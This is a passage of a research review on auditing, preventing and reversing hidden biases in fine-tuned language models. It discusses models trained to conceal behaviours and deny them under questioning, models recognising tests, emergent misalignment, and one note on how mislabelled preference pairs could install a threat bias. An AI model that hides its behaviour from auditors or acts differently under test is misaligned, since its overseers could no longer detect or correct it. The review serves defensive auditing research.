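These figures show that models can recognise tests when asked to, not that they do so unprompted or change their behaviour as a result. Counting remarks about being tested in a model's written reasoning gives only a lower limit on how often it recognises tests, because it may recognise one without mentioning it.

Kaplan's questions were easy to recognise as tests. Two judging models rated them 6 out of 7 on average for how test-like they looked. But among the questions about self-interest, answers to the more test-like ones changed at least as much as answers to the others. Qwen mentioned tests most often, in 75% of its reasoning, in a setting where its answers had not changed at all. Recognising the tests therefore probably doesn't explain Kaplan's results. A model trained to hide its bias could still do so when it recognised a test, but Kaplan did not study such models.

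The standard scenes about laughing teenagers and hallway bumps are poor tests because a model may have seen them in its training data. Ordinary user messages would be harder to recognise as tests, especially requests to summarise a dispute or draft a reply to a colleague, where a hostile reading would be incidental to the task. Even these would not reveal a bias that appears only with a cue the tester never uses.

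### Compared with what?

Nearly all these methods require a trusted earlier version of the model. Another company's model is a poor substitute. In Fong and colleagues' study, the share of negative explanations ranged from 22% for Phi-4 to 40% for Llama-3.3-70B, and nobody had deliberately biased either. A tester who used Phi-4 as the standard might wrongly conclude that someone had tampered with Llama.

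For a public open model, the tester can usually download the original from its developer and run both versions on the same server. Using the same server matters because the unmodified Qwen's results varied by up to about 3 points between Kaplan's servers. A customer of a closed chatbot may have no earlier version to run, since providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. The customer can save the old answers but can't ask the old model new questions. If the developer introduced the bias before the first release, outsiders have never had an unbiased version.

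The remaining option is to test the model against known facts. If it calls 60% of clearly benign scenes hostile, it is making mistakes regardless of how an earlier version answered. Smaller biases are harder to judge, because the criterion depends on how obvious the tester made the clues. Dong and colleagues solved this problem for humidifiers with a rule for calculating how much each tool would help, but no such rule exists for how suspicious a model should be of a neighbour who looks at a house.

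## Can an auditor find a bias nobody has described?

An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can sometimes find a hidden change in a model, but the chances depend on the model's training and on what the auditor can inspect. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 56 altered models. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of attempts, and the best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. None of the behaviours was a threat bias, and no known study has run such a search on a model with one.

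### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain contexts.

The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. Half of the models learned from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents reporting that PRISM-4 behaved this way. Many of these models readily admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to confess. The weaker form of this training showed the models examples of denials, and the stronger form also penalised confessions. The 14 behaviours, two implanting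 methods and two forms of denial training give 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses. Another language model checked whether any were right. The investigator repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools. A real auditor can't make ten guesses and count the best one. Every model also had something to find, so the results don't show how often the investigator would report a false finding on an unaltered model.

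| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of 50 standard test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the audited model continues plain text outside any conversation. In user sampling, it writes what a user might say, and in prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer. These tools worked better than ordinary chat only when a second model wrote up to 100 varied prompts and ran them all at once.

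Most of the improvement came from the models trained on documents, where text completion with a helper succeeded in more than 80% of attempts. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may reproduce part of one when it continues a text. The hardest models to audit had learned from conversations and had the stronger denial training. Success on these averaged 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Milano and Marocco's paranoid models also learned from examples of the behaviour rather than descriptions of it, so they may be closer to this harder group, although nobody trained them to deny anything.

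Tools that read or change a model's activations helped only with the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker denial training. For that group, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference to the success rate on conversation-trained models with the same denial training. On models with the stronger denial training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

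### Why useful evidence often failed to help

The investigator often ignored a useful tool or followed a misleading one. In two thirds of the attempts where it had text completion without a helper, it never used the tool. Steering models towards honesty made them report faults they did not have, and the investigator then pursued these false leads. The summaries of standard test conversations drew its attention to self-preservation, a problem it almost never raised otherwise, and it asked far fewer questions of its own when it had them.

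The investigator could also misread clear evidence. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for a tendency to agree with users. It could similarly mistake a threat-biased model's needless warnings for ordinary caution.

The behaviour closest to an interpretation bias is probably "Contextual Optimism", in which a model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. Like a threat bias, it skews the model's judgements in one direction, but the skew is favourable and depends on a cue. Ordinary chat rarely revealed it, and no internal tool helped. User sampling with a helper revealed it in 15 of 16 attempts on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one, both with the weaker denial training. The models had invented users who worked at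 Anthropic, so the investigator knew what to test. A model trained on suspicious neighbours might likewise invent users who are worried about their neighbours.

Another behaviour, scepticism about specific AI regulations, resembles suspicion of one kind of thing. In a document-trained model with the weaker denial training, the auditor identified this behaviour in one of 16 attempts using ordinary chat, compared with 15 of 16 using text completion and 15 of 16 using prefilling with a helper.

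A general threat bias might also appear too rarely in the answers to stand out. Suppose a helper writes 100 prompts, two of which describe an ambiguous act, and the bias raises the chance of a needless warning on each of those two from 10% to 30%. The 100 answers will contain only 0.4 extra warnings on average. Asking the helper for more prompts about other people's behaviour would improve the chance of finding the bias, but an auditor with no particular suspicion has little reason to ask for them.

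Sheshadri and colleagues did find one fault that nobody had planted on purpose. They used a language model to search 11,060 of the investigator's transcripts for odd behaviour other than the hidden one. In about a fifth of them, the audited model finished its answer and then wrote the user's next message. A mistake in the data for the stronger denial training caused this, so the researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. This shows that a search without a target can work, though the fault was conspicuous and common. The researchers could not reliably reproduce the other oddities it found.

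### Reading the difference between two models

None of the AuditBench tools compared the altered model with the original. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how much such a comparison can reveal. They gave both models the same 10,000 web texts, chosen without regard to the fine-tuning, and recorded the activations in a middle layer for each of the first five tokens. They then averaged the differences:

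$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_n) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_n)\right]$$

Here $x_n$ is one of the *N* texts and $h_j$ is the list of activations at token *j*. Averaging largely cancels differences that vary from text to text but keeps anything that fine-tuning adds to every text. Suppose fine-tuning shifts one activation by 0.1 in every text, and random variation has a standard deviation of 1. Over 10,000 texts, the standard deviation of the average is 1/√10,000, or 0.01, so the shift is ten times as large as the random variation.

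The researchers then turned the average difference into words. They inserted it into a model just as the model was about to repeat a word, and recorded which words became likely. For a Qwen model that had picked up a preference for cats from training on number sequences, the likely words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". They also steered the tuned model by adding a multiple of the difference while it answered unrelated requests. When they steered a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks instead.

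An investigator based on GPT-5 received both kinds of result for 33 fine-tuned models and could ask each model and its original five questions. It identified at least the broad subject or aim of the training in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an investigator that had 50 questions but no activation differences. For more detailed descriptions, the success rates were 30% and 1%.

The method would probably reveal that Milano and Marocco's training data was about other people's ambiguous acts, since every example for paranoia shared that subject. It might not reveal whether the model favours suspicious or trusting explanations, because a version trained to choose the trusting explanation of the same events could also produce words such as "neighbour". The auditor would still need to test both versions on matched harmless and hostile scenes.

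Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If all the training texts share a theme, a model can reduce its penalty by representing that theme even where it is irrelevant. Mixing in unrelated text makes this less useful, and in their tests it removed most of the trace. One unrelated text for every ten training texts weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, the investigator's average score never rose above the level for naming the broad subject. The unrelated text sometimes also weakened what the model was supposed to learn.

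A bias limited to certain situations would also be hard to find this way because averaging over many texts dilutes it. If one text in a thousand describes an ambiguous act, and the bias shifts the activation by 1 in those texts only, the average shift is 0.001, a tenth of the noise in the earlier example. Texts full of ambiguous encounters would work better, but to choose them the auditor would again need some idea of what to look for.

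### Comparing scores, weights and answers

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compared only the scores that the two models give to possible next tokens. For each token *v* after a text *x*, the difference is

$$\Delta_v(x) = z_v^{\text{tuned}}(x) - z_v^{\text{original}}(x)$$

With its recommended settings, the method examines 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts, lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and counts how often each token makes the lists. This can reveal changes that never appear in the model's answers. If a word's probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the model will still hardly ever write it, but its score will have risen by about 4.6.

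This method found more relevant words than activation differences did, even when the training data was mixed with twice as much unrelated data. Kocher and colleagues also tested it on a model trained to hold, and then hide, 52 false beliefs about what reward models (programs that score answers during training) prefer. The top words pointed to at least a third of the false beliefs. One of these words was "chocolate", because the model had learned to believe that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate. Spanish texts revealed a belief about colour words that English texts had not.

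Kocher and colleagues already had the list of beliefs when they looked for matches. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" would not know whether the model recommended it or avoided it. Milano and Marocco found that "threat" was one of the words that had become more likely in their altered models. Words like that would be easier to interpret.

Other methods compare the weights or the finished answers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes one that subtracts the original weights from the altered ones and looks for the directions in which the change is largest. A small adapter leaves few directions to check, since one of rank 16 can change each matrix's output along at most 16. The paper notes that this method's published scores cannot be compared with those for activation differences, because researchers tested the two on different kinds of hidden change.

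In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe how two models' answers differ. Overall, this worked about as well as a comparison using a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool that revealed GPT-4o's toxic persona, and the descriptions were typically more abstract. That could help an auditor here, because "assumes bad intent more often" is more useful than a list of words about neighbours.

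### The model organism lottery

A detection method's success may reflect how researchers built their test models more than how good the method is. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this with 61 model organisms built from two small models of about one billion weights each. Each model organism had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts. The researchers used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. Differences in detection would then have to come mainly from something other than how often the models displayed the quirk.

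One of Szablewski and colleagues' four main detection tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. An auditor could record a model's activations while it reads about a neighbour, feed them to the oracle and ask what they represent. In their tests, the researchers gave the oracle activations from texts unrelated to the quirk, and a separate language model tried to work out the quirk from the oracle's answers.

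Detection rates varied greatly between models with the same quirk, and no ranking of the training methods held across all quirks, tools and original models. Quirks were usually among the hardest to find when the researchers had worked them into the original developer's training data instead of adding them afterwards. Quirks that a model had learned from another altered model's answers were also hard to find. The oracle method identified them 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. Retraining with the examples in a different order changed the results little, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain these gaps.

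These results also weaken the conclusion that ordinary data removes the trace. When Szablewski and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated data, the oracle method's accuracy fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose substantially in two and hardly changed in four. They kept the strength of the quirk roughly constant, whereas mixing sometimes weakened the learned behaviour in Minder and colleagues' models. This may explain part of the disagreement, but the two studies also used different tools.

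Finding the bias in Milano and Marocco's models would therefore be weak evidence that the same tool could find a bias that a developer introduced during a model's main training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises a related doubt about whether a tool that helps find implanted behaviours also helps find those that arise naturally.

Activation oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes, so suspicion could be present even if an oracle did not report it. An oracle's answer might also be based on the words in the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tests for this by giving the oracle the same words after different earlier passages and checking whether its answer changes. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that oracles do not yet clearly help AI investigators, despite some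 successes in AuditBench. In one of these, an oracle helped the investigator identify the scepticism about AI regulation in 14 of 16 attempts.

### Monitoring a list of traits

An auditor who cannot name the bias can still check a long list of traits. A developer can save copies of a model during fine-tuning and measure how far each has moved along a trait direction *v*:

$$m_t = \frac{(\bar{h}_t - \bar{h}_0)\cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

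Here $\bar{h}_0$ is the average of the activations on a fixed set of texts before training, and $\bar{h}_t$ is the average after *t* steps. The dot multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results, and dividing by the length of *v* keeps that length from affecting the value. A rising value means the model is moving towards the trait. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that Anthropic did something similar with another technique, model diffing, to follow how Claude Sonnet 4.5 became better at recognising tests during training.

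A rising value is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove there is a bias, because harmless training can also change such values, as it did in Kaplan's experiment. A developer would need a second training run on harmless data to see how much the value normally moves. For threat bias, the obvious direction to monitor is the difference between hostile and harmless interpretations of the same events, which is similar to the direction Wu and Shi used to steer Gemma.

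*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) used trait directions to audit two finished open models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for 53 traits. None was exactly a threat bias. The closest were "angry", whose definition includes attributing bad intent, and "neuroticism", which includes vigilance toward threat.

For each trait, they steered the model at increasing strengths while another copy of gpt-oss-20b scored its answers from 0 to 100. They called a trait "natural" if it scored at least 70 without steering and steering added no more than 10 points. A trait was "steerable" if it started below 70 and steering added at least 10. A trait was "intractable" if steering had little effect or they could not find a usable direction.

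In Qwen, anger and neuroticism were among the generic traits that steering increased most. An unmodified model can therefore have a strong capacity for hostile or fearful answers that it rarely gives, so finding that capacity is not evidence of tampering. A threat bias should instead raise the model's score without steering above that of an earlier version.

An empty result can also mislead. Zeng and colleagues could not compute a direction for "evil" in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the examples they needed. They computed one from an altered public version of the model, and it worked in the original too. For Qwen, a full check took almost ten hours per trait on one GPU, or about 500 hours for all 53 traits. Scoring only unsteered answers gave the same label for 92.5% of the traits, so a faster first pass is possible. But any list of traits still misses a bias that none of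 them describes.

### What each level of access allows

The table compares auditors with different access. Their success rates are not directly comparable, because Minder and colleagues counted identifying the broad subject as a success, whereas AuditBench required auditors to identify the specific behaviour and used models trained to deny it.

| What the auditor has | What it allows | Best evidence so far |
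|---|---|---|
| Original and altered weights | Comparing activations, token scores, weights and answers | Broad subject found in 91% of 33 models |
| Altered weights only | Text completion, activation oracles, a list of traits | Hidden behaviour found in 58.0% of attempts |
| Chat with the altered model only | Questions and follow-up questions | Hidden behaviour found in 35.5% of attempts |

The 58.0% belongs in the second row because text completion requires control over the exact text that enters the model, which anyone running open weights has, even though it doesn't involve reading the model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues describe their basic chat tools as similar to what most commercial services offer, so 35.5% is the better guide for an ordinary customer. A customer who can also query the original model could have a language model compare the two sets of answers, as Kempf and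 colleagues did.

An auditor who has the model's weights can also use an introspection adapter, which prompts the model to describe its own learned behaviours. With one, the AuditBench investigator succeeded in 59% of attempts. Shenoy and colleagues reported 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues, using the corrected models, reported 58.0% for text completion, so the adapter may be little or no better. Its false reports also remain a drawback.

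If the developer introduced the bias before the first release, an outside auditor has no unbiased version to compare the model with. Szablewski and colleagues found that their tools generally worked better with a reference model, and noted that many leading models lack a natural one. Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters on models that already had a hidden behaviour, as an auditor in this position would have to. The models then described the behaviour in 8% to 10% of answers, compared with 22% to 26% when the behaviour was added later.

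*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* extends internal comparisons to models with different designs, but another company's model would still be a poor reference. An auditor who can only chat with a closed model has even less information. They would probably have to notice something odd by chance, such as a strange warning about a neighbour, and then test directly for the bias it suggests.

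## Can it be stopped before or during training?

A developer can try to stop a threat bias from forming either by screening the training data for examples that would teach it or by constraining training so that the model can't move far towards it. Both methods have worked against other harmful dispositions, mostly in small open models, though one way of constraining training made the problem worse. No known study has tested either method on a threat bias.

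### Tracing examples to the traits they strengthen

To screen data for a disposition, a developer needs to know which examples strengthen it. In an August 2026 search of web pages, Vetter and colleagues ranked pages by a persona feature's average strength over the text. Fine-tuning on a feature's 1,000 highest-ranked pages strengthened that feature in 21 of the 23 cases they tried. They didn't test whether removing such pages from pretraining would weaken the features.

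Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, tested removing harmful examples from fine-tuning data. They mixed ordinary examples with an equal number of bad ones, such as harmful medical advice, insecure code or faulty maths, and trained two models with seven or eight billion weights. They ranked every example by how strongly it pushed a model towards traits such as "evil", then retrained without the highest-ranked ones. This substantially lowered the trait in every setting. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could make a model more "evil" than training on the whole mixture. With insecure code, a model trained on the full mixture scored about 1 out of 100 for evil, and one trained on only the selected examples scored about ten times as high. A filter that misses a few strong examples may therefore achieve little.

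The most reliable of their ranking methods estimates how training on an example would change the weights, and how that change would affect the trait. It took 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples. A cheaper method, projection difference, took 142 seconds:

$$\text{score} = v \cdot [a(x, y) - a(x, y')]$$

Here $v$ is the trait direction, $a(x, y)$ is the model's activations for question $x$ with the training answer $y$, and $y'$ is the answer the model would have given anyway. Suppose a training answer says that a neighbour who merely stopped outside is keeping watch. It might score 3.0 along a suspicion direction and the model's own answer 0.5, a difference of 2.5. If the neighbour had photographed the locks, the same training answer might score 3.0 and the model's own answer 2.8, a difference of only 0.2, so the example would teach the model almost nothing new about suspicion.

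The fastest method took 57 seconds because it skips the model's own answer. It would give both examples a score of 3.0, so a developer who relied on it might discard the justified warning along with the biased one. It sometimes failed entirely on the faulty maths, which has no obvious connection with evil. Milano and Marocco's training answers were only option numbers, so a fast filter might have little to measure there too.

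Yet filtering, the method that takes the fewest resources, did best on a real dataset of human-written conversations, of which 2% to 3% were toxic. Training a Qwen model on all the English conversations raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the filter ranked safest gave a score of 0.8, and the model did equally well on an instruction-following test. Evidently, removing a lot of data can do little harm when the aim is general helpfulness, but a customer with 1,000 specialised examples would need more than 50 of them.

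### What content rules miss

A company that offers fine-tuning can also reject examples that break its content rules, but the remaining examples may be enough to teach the disposition. In the Dark Triad study, one provider's rules removed 20 of the 64 psychopathy statements, and training on the rest still shifted the models.

Content rules would probably work even less well against a threat bias. A rule against violent or abusive text does not cover the statement that a neighbour may be watching the house. The problem is the pattern across many examples, as it was with the harmless-looking answers that fitted Hitler's biography. Covert data like Cho and colleagues' is even harder to filter, because it never mentions the group that the model learns to treat as a threat.

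A service could instead look at the whole dataset. It could pick out the examples that involve ambiguous behaviour, have the original model answer the same questions, and compare how often each set of answers assumes bad intent. If 90% of the uploaded answers did so and only 20% of the original model's did, the service should ask the customer why. There may be a good reason, such as the examples coming from confirmed fraud cases.

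### Harmful shares too small to see in the answers

Screening can also happen after training but before release. Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, claims to detect fine-tuning data in which only 1% of the examples are harmful, even though the model's answers show nothing until the share reaches 7.5%. CANARY checks the trained model, so it can't say which examples to remove. It compares the model's activations *h* with the original's on 10 to 30 ordinary prompts:

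$$S(x) = \lVert \text{filter}\,[h_{\text{tuned}}(x) - h_{\text{original}}(x)] \rVert^2$$

A sparse autoencoder filters out features related mainly to writing style, and the score is the squared size of what remains. A developer then compares the scores with those from a model fine-tuned on clean data.

Parekh tested CANARY mainly on a Qwen model with half a billion weights, trained on medical advice. It separated contaminated models from clean ones perfectly (an AUROC of 1.000) at every share of contaminated data from 1% to 20%. Training on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens produced no signal. Results were similar on two other small models and weaker on a third, SmolLM2, where the AUROC was about 0.82.

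The claim that the answers show no sign of contamination is less well supported. Parekh counted contamination as visible only if more than 5% of the answers were harmful, and the reported percentages come from a set of 30 prompts, so at least two answers had to be harmful. A model that gave harmful answers 5% of the time would pass this test more than half the time. A larger test might have found the harm at a lower share.

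Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable share of harmful data assumes that the score rises in proportion to that share. But the gap between contaminated and clean models was 3.28 standard deviations at 1% harmful data and only 3.67 at 20%, so something other than the amount of harmful data may account for much of it. Nobody appears to have replicated the detection result.

Evidence from a much larger model supports the general idea, though not the 1% figure. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples with varying shares of wrong answers. Misaligned answers appeared once the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Activation of the "toxic persona" feature had already risen substantially at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero.

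CANARY is also weaker on training with small adapters, the kind most relevant here. With an adapter of rank 4, its AUROC fell to between 0.82 and 0.86. Parekh argues that such a small adapter limits how much lasting harm an attacker can do, but the experiments didn't measure that. Milano and Marocco produced a strong bias with an adapter of rank 16. CANARY might also treat a threat bias as harmless, like the legal persona, because suspicious answers contain little openly harmful content.

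### Penalising movement away from the original

If biased examples get through the screening, the training procedure can still limit what the model learns from them. One method adds a penalty for moving away from the original model's outputs:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{new}} \parallel \pi_{\text{original}})$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning penalty, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the KL divergence between the new model and the original. Training adjusts the new model to make the total as small as possible.

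In the earlier "People are" example, suppose the training data always continues with "watching". Raising that word's probability from 10% to 60% lowers the task penalty from 2.30 to 0.51, but raises the KL divergence from zero to 0.82. With $\lambda$ at 1, the total falls to 1.33, so the model still learns the bias. With $\lambda$ at 5, the total would rise to 4.63, so training would settle on a smaller change. The model would still shift slightly towards the bias, because a small shift adds very little divergence. The KL penalty also limits how much the model learns from anything useful in the data.

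Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared this penalty with ordinary fine-tuning and four other training objectives. (The paper prints the formula with a minus sign, which would reward the model for moving away.) They trained small adapters on harmless data about maths, engineering, law and cybersecurity, then measured persona drift by how much the models endorsed Dark Triad statements. Ordinary fine-tuning caused clear drift after 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of training. Two of the six objectives, the KL penalty and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), caused no statistically significant drift at any amount of training.

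ORPO learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. As Vennemeyer and colleagues write it, its objective is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \lambda \log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log P(y^+ \mid x) - \log P(y^- \mid x)$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the model finds both answers equally likely, the extra penalty is 0.69 times $\lambda$. If it finds the preferred answer ten times as likely, the penalty falls to about 0.10 times $\lambda$.

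The rejected answers included unsafe ones, so ORPO training included safety information that ordinary fine-tuning lacked. That can't fully explain ORPO's stability, because models trained on such pairs with direct preference optimisation still drifted. ORPO also slowed learning. After 800,000 tokens of maths training, a Llama model answered 60.0% of test questions correctly with ORPO, compared with 73.5% with inoculation prompting, which did allow drift. The KL penalty slowed learning too, and it didn't make the model safer in every respect. Averaged over all amounts of maths training, attempts to get around the model's restrictions succeeded 11.5% of the time with the KL penalty and 8.5% with ordinary fine-tuning.

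Since all the training data was harmless, these results show that the methods protect against accidental drift. Someone who wanted to induce a threat bias could mark the hostile readings as preferred and the benign ones as rejected, and ORPO would teach the bias more directly than ordinary fine-tuning. The KL penalty doesn't depend on those labels, so it is the better safeguard when a developer doesn't trust the data.

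A KL penalty might still leave part of the bias in place. Soligo and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that this penalty let a model learn a narrow harmful behaviour without becoming broadly misaligned. But a threat bias is harmful even when it is narrow. A model that suspected only neighbours would be better than one that also lied and endorsed violence, but it would still frighten people about their neighbours.

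### Blocking a direction during training

A more targeted constraint leaves most of the model free to change and blocks only the unwanted trait. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code while removing a misaligned persona's direction from its activations:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{p})\,\hat{p}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the direction, scaled to length 1. The subtraction removes the part of *h* along this direction and leaves the rest unchanged. Drake and Eberstadt applied it to a group of late layers throughout training and switched it off before testing. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, while blocking a random direction left them at 4.4%. The result held in three training runs. The model still wrote insecure code about as often as the model trained with a random direction blocked (8.0% and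 10.4%).

They think the persona is a shortcut because a small adapter can easily lower its training loss by strengthening a character who would write bad code. If that route is closed, the adapter has to learn the coding habit separately. Consistent with this, training all the weights on the same data produced misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time, compared with 3.4% for an adapter. But training all the weights isn't a general defence. When the same model was trained on harmful medical advice, 22% of its answers were misaligned after training all the weights and 25% after training an adapter.

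In another experiment with the medical advice, Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights and steered the model away from the persona by subtracting a fixed amount of the persona's direction during training. Misaligned answers became more common. In a model with seven billion weights, they rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three runs, and one run reached 51.2%. In the 32-billion-weight model, they rose from 19.2% to 28.4%. Steering in random directions did not increase them.

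Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that training compensated for the steering. For example, if giving the harmful answers requires a strength of 3 along the persona direction and the steering subtracts 2, the weights must supply 5. When the steering stops, that 5 remains. They describe this as the reverse of an earlier method, which adds the direction during training so that the weights need to supply less of it.

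They also suggest that removing a direction works when it is a shortcut and backfires when it is part of a larger solution, as they think it is for openly harmful advice. The two experiments differed in too many ways to establish this, including the data, the number of weights trained and the operation itself. Nadaf's block completely prevented misalignment when used while training an adapter on bad advice, so openly harmful data doesn't always make removal backfire. The operation may matter more. A block deletes whatever the weights add along the direction in the blocked layers, so adding more has no benefit, whereas adding more can outweigh a fixed subtraction.

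The block's effect also depends on where it is applied. When Nadaf applied it to the weight updates instead of the activations, it made almost no difference (26.6% misaligned answers, compared with 26.7% without it). *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a milder alternative, a penalty that applies only when chosen persona features move past their original level in the harmful direction. To choose the features, a developer first has to train a misaligned model.

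For a threat bias, the obvious direction to block is the difference between hostile and harmless readings of the same event. Nadaf's block also stopped the model learning the bad advice, which would help here because the developer wants to keep the biased readings out. But the block might also stop a fraud-detection model from learning to recognise real fraud. Anyone trying this should test the finished model on matched harmless and hostile scenes with the block switched off, because that is when Drake and Eberstadt's steered models turned out worse.

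### Who can use these defences

All these defences depend on whoever controls the training wanting to avoid the bias. A developer can use all of them, and they are most useful against planted data, biased text from another model, or a careless supplier. They could also stop a single employee from adding a bias if someone else runs the checks.

A fine-tuning service can screen what customers upload, choose the training objective and compare the result with the original model before releasing it. But customers pay for the model to change, and a strong penalty for departing from the original would hinder both a customer who wants to frighten people and a bank that needs a more suspicious fraud checker. The service would have to ask what the model is for and set the limits to suit that use.

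Someone who trains open weights to install the bias can leave the defences out, and so can a developer who wants its own model to be suspicious. People who later receive such a model can't screen data they have never seen or change training that has already finished. They can only audit the model and decide whether to use it.

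## Can an installed bias be undone?

Restoring the original weights undoes an installed bias completely. Anyone without them must retrain the altered model or correct it while it runs, and either remedy can leave part of the bias. Nearly all the evidence on these remedies comes from models trained on insecure code or harmful advice. Milano and Marocco called it an open question whether "therapeutic fine-tuning" could reverse the changes in their paranoid and depressed models, and no later study appears to have reported such a reversal.

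### With the original weights

The simplest remedy is to replace the altered model with the original. If the bias is in a separate adapter, unloading the adapter has the same effect, because the model then computes with *W* instead of *W* + *BA*. Anyone who kept Milano and Marocco's adapters separate could remove the paranoia at once.

An adapter can also run at partial strength. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in language models, describes a detachable adapter with an adjustable strength α:

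$$h = Wx + \alpha\,BAx$$

Here *x* is the input to one layer and *h* is its output. Setting α to 1 gives the adapter its full effect, and setting it to 0 restores the original model. Turning a biased adapter down is a poor substitute for removing it. Suppose the full adapter raises the probability of a threatening reading from 18% to 89%. If halving the adapter's strength halves the change in the scores, the probability is still 57%.

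Merging the adapter into the weights makes it harder to remove. Anyone who has the adapter file can still subtract its update, *BA*, and recover the original weights, apart from rounding errors. But if the merged model was trained further, the subtraction leaves those later changes in place, even though they were learned with the adapter present.

Replacing the whole model also discards anything useful it learned along with the bias. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested a narrower repair on three misaligned models. It replaced the outputs of a few attention heads (the parts of a model that carry information between tokens) with the original model's outputs for the same heads, so the repair still requires the original model. This reduced misaligned answers substantially more than replacing random heads in the same layers did, and the answers stayed coherent. The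 number of correct answers on a 30-question maths test changed by at most one, but a test that short would miss most side effects.

### Retraining on good examples

Someone without the original weights can fine-tune the altered model again on good examples. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on a GPT-4o model that had become broadly misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They trained it on secure code, and after 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous answer. Training it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps. The paper's summary table gives 200 examples as the number that fully suppressed the misalignment.

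The choice of good examples still affected how well retraining fixed the original fault. The model retrained on secure code wrote insecure code less often than the one retrained on health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that training in the original domain reverses the earlier lesson more effectively, while training in another domain mainly suppresses its spread. With a threat bias, the original lesson is the main harm, so examples of generally good behaviour may not be enough. The retraining data should include ambiguous events with sensible interpretations. It should also include some real threats, because otherwise the model may learn that nothing is a threat.

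Wang and colleagues limited their claim to this type of misalignment. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour became less common, but some kinds were still above their original levels after 180 steps.

A later study casts doubt on how much such a quick recovery means. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first the results looked even better than OpenAI's. About 40 safe examples realigned the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

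The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues trimmed the safe answers to a similar length, the apparent immunity disappeared and the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again. They saw similar trends with medical advice. Longer answers contain more tokens to learn from, and a model that has learned to write at length may respond differently to short examples. The study doesn't establish which of these mattered.

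In their abstract, Rao and colleagues make the stronger claim that rapid realignment largely disappears once length is controlled. But their results mainly show that a realigned model can become misaligned again, and one caption still describes realignment soon after the correction. The study, which used a single model, is therefore better evidence against a lasting cure than against a quick one. Milano and Marocco's target answers were single option numbers, so retraining in the same format would at least avoid the length problem.

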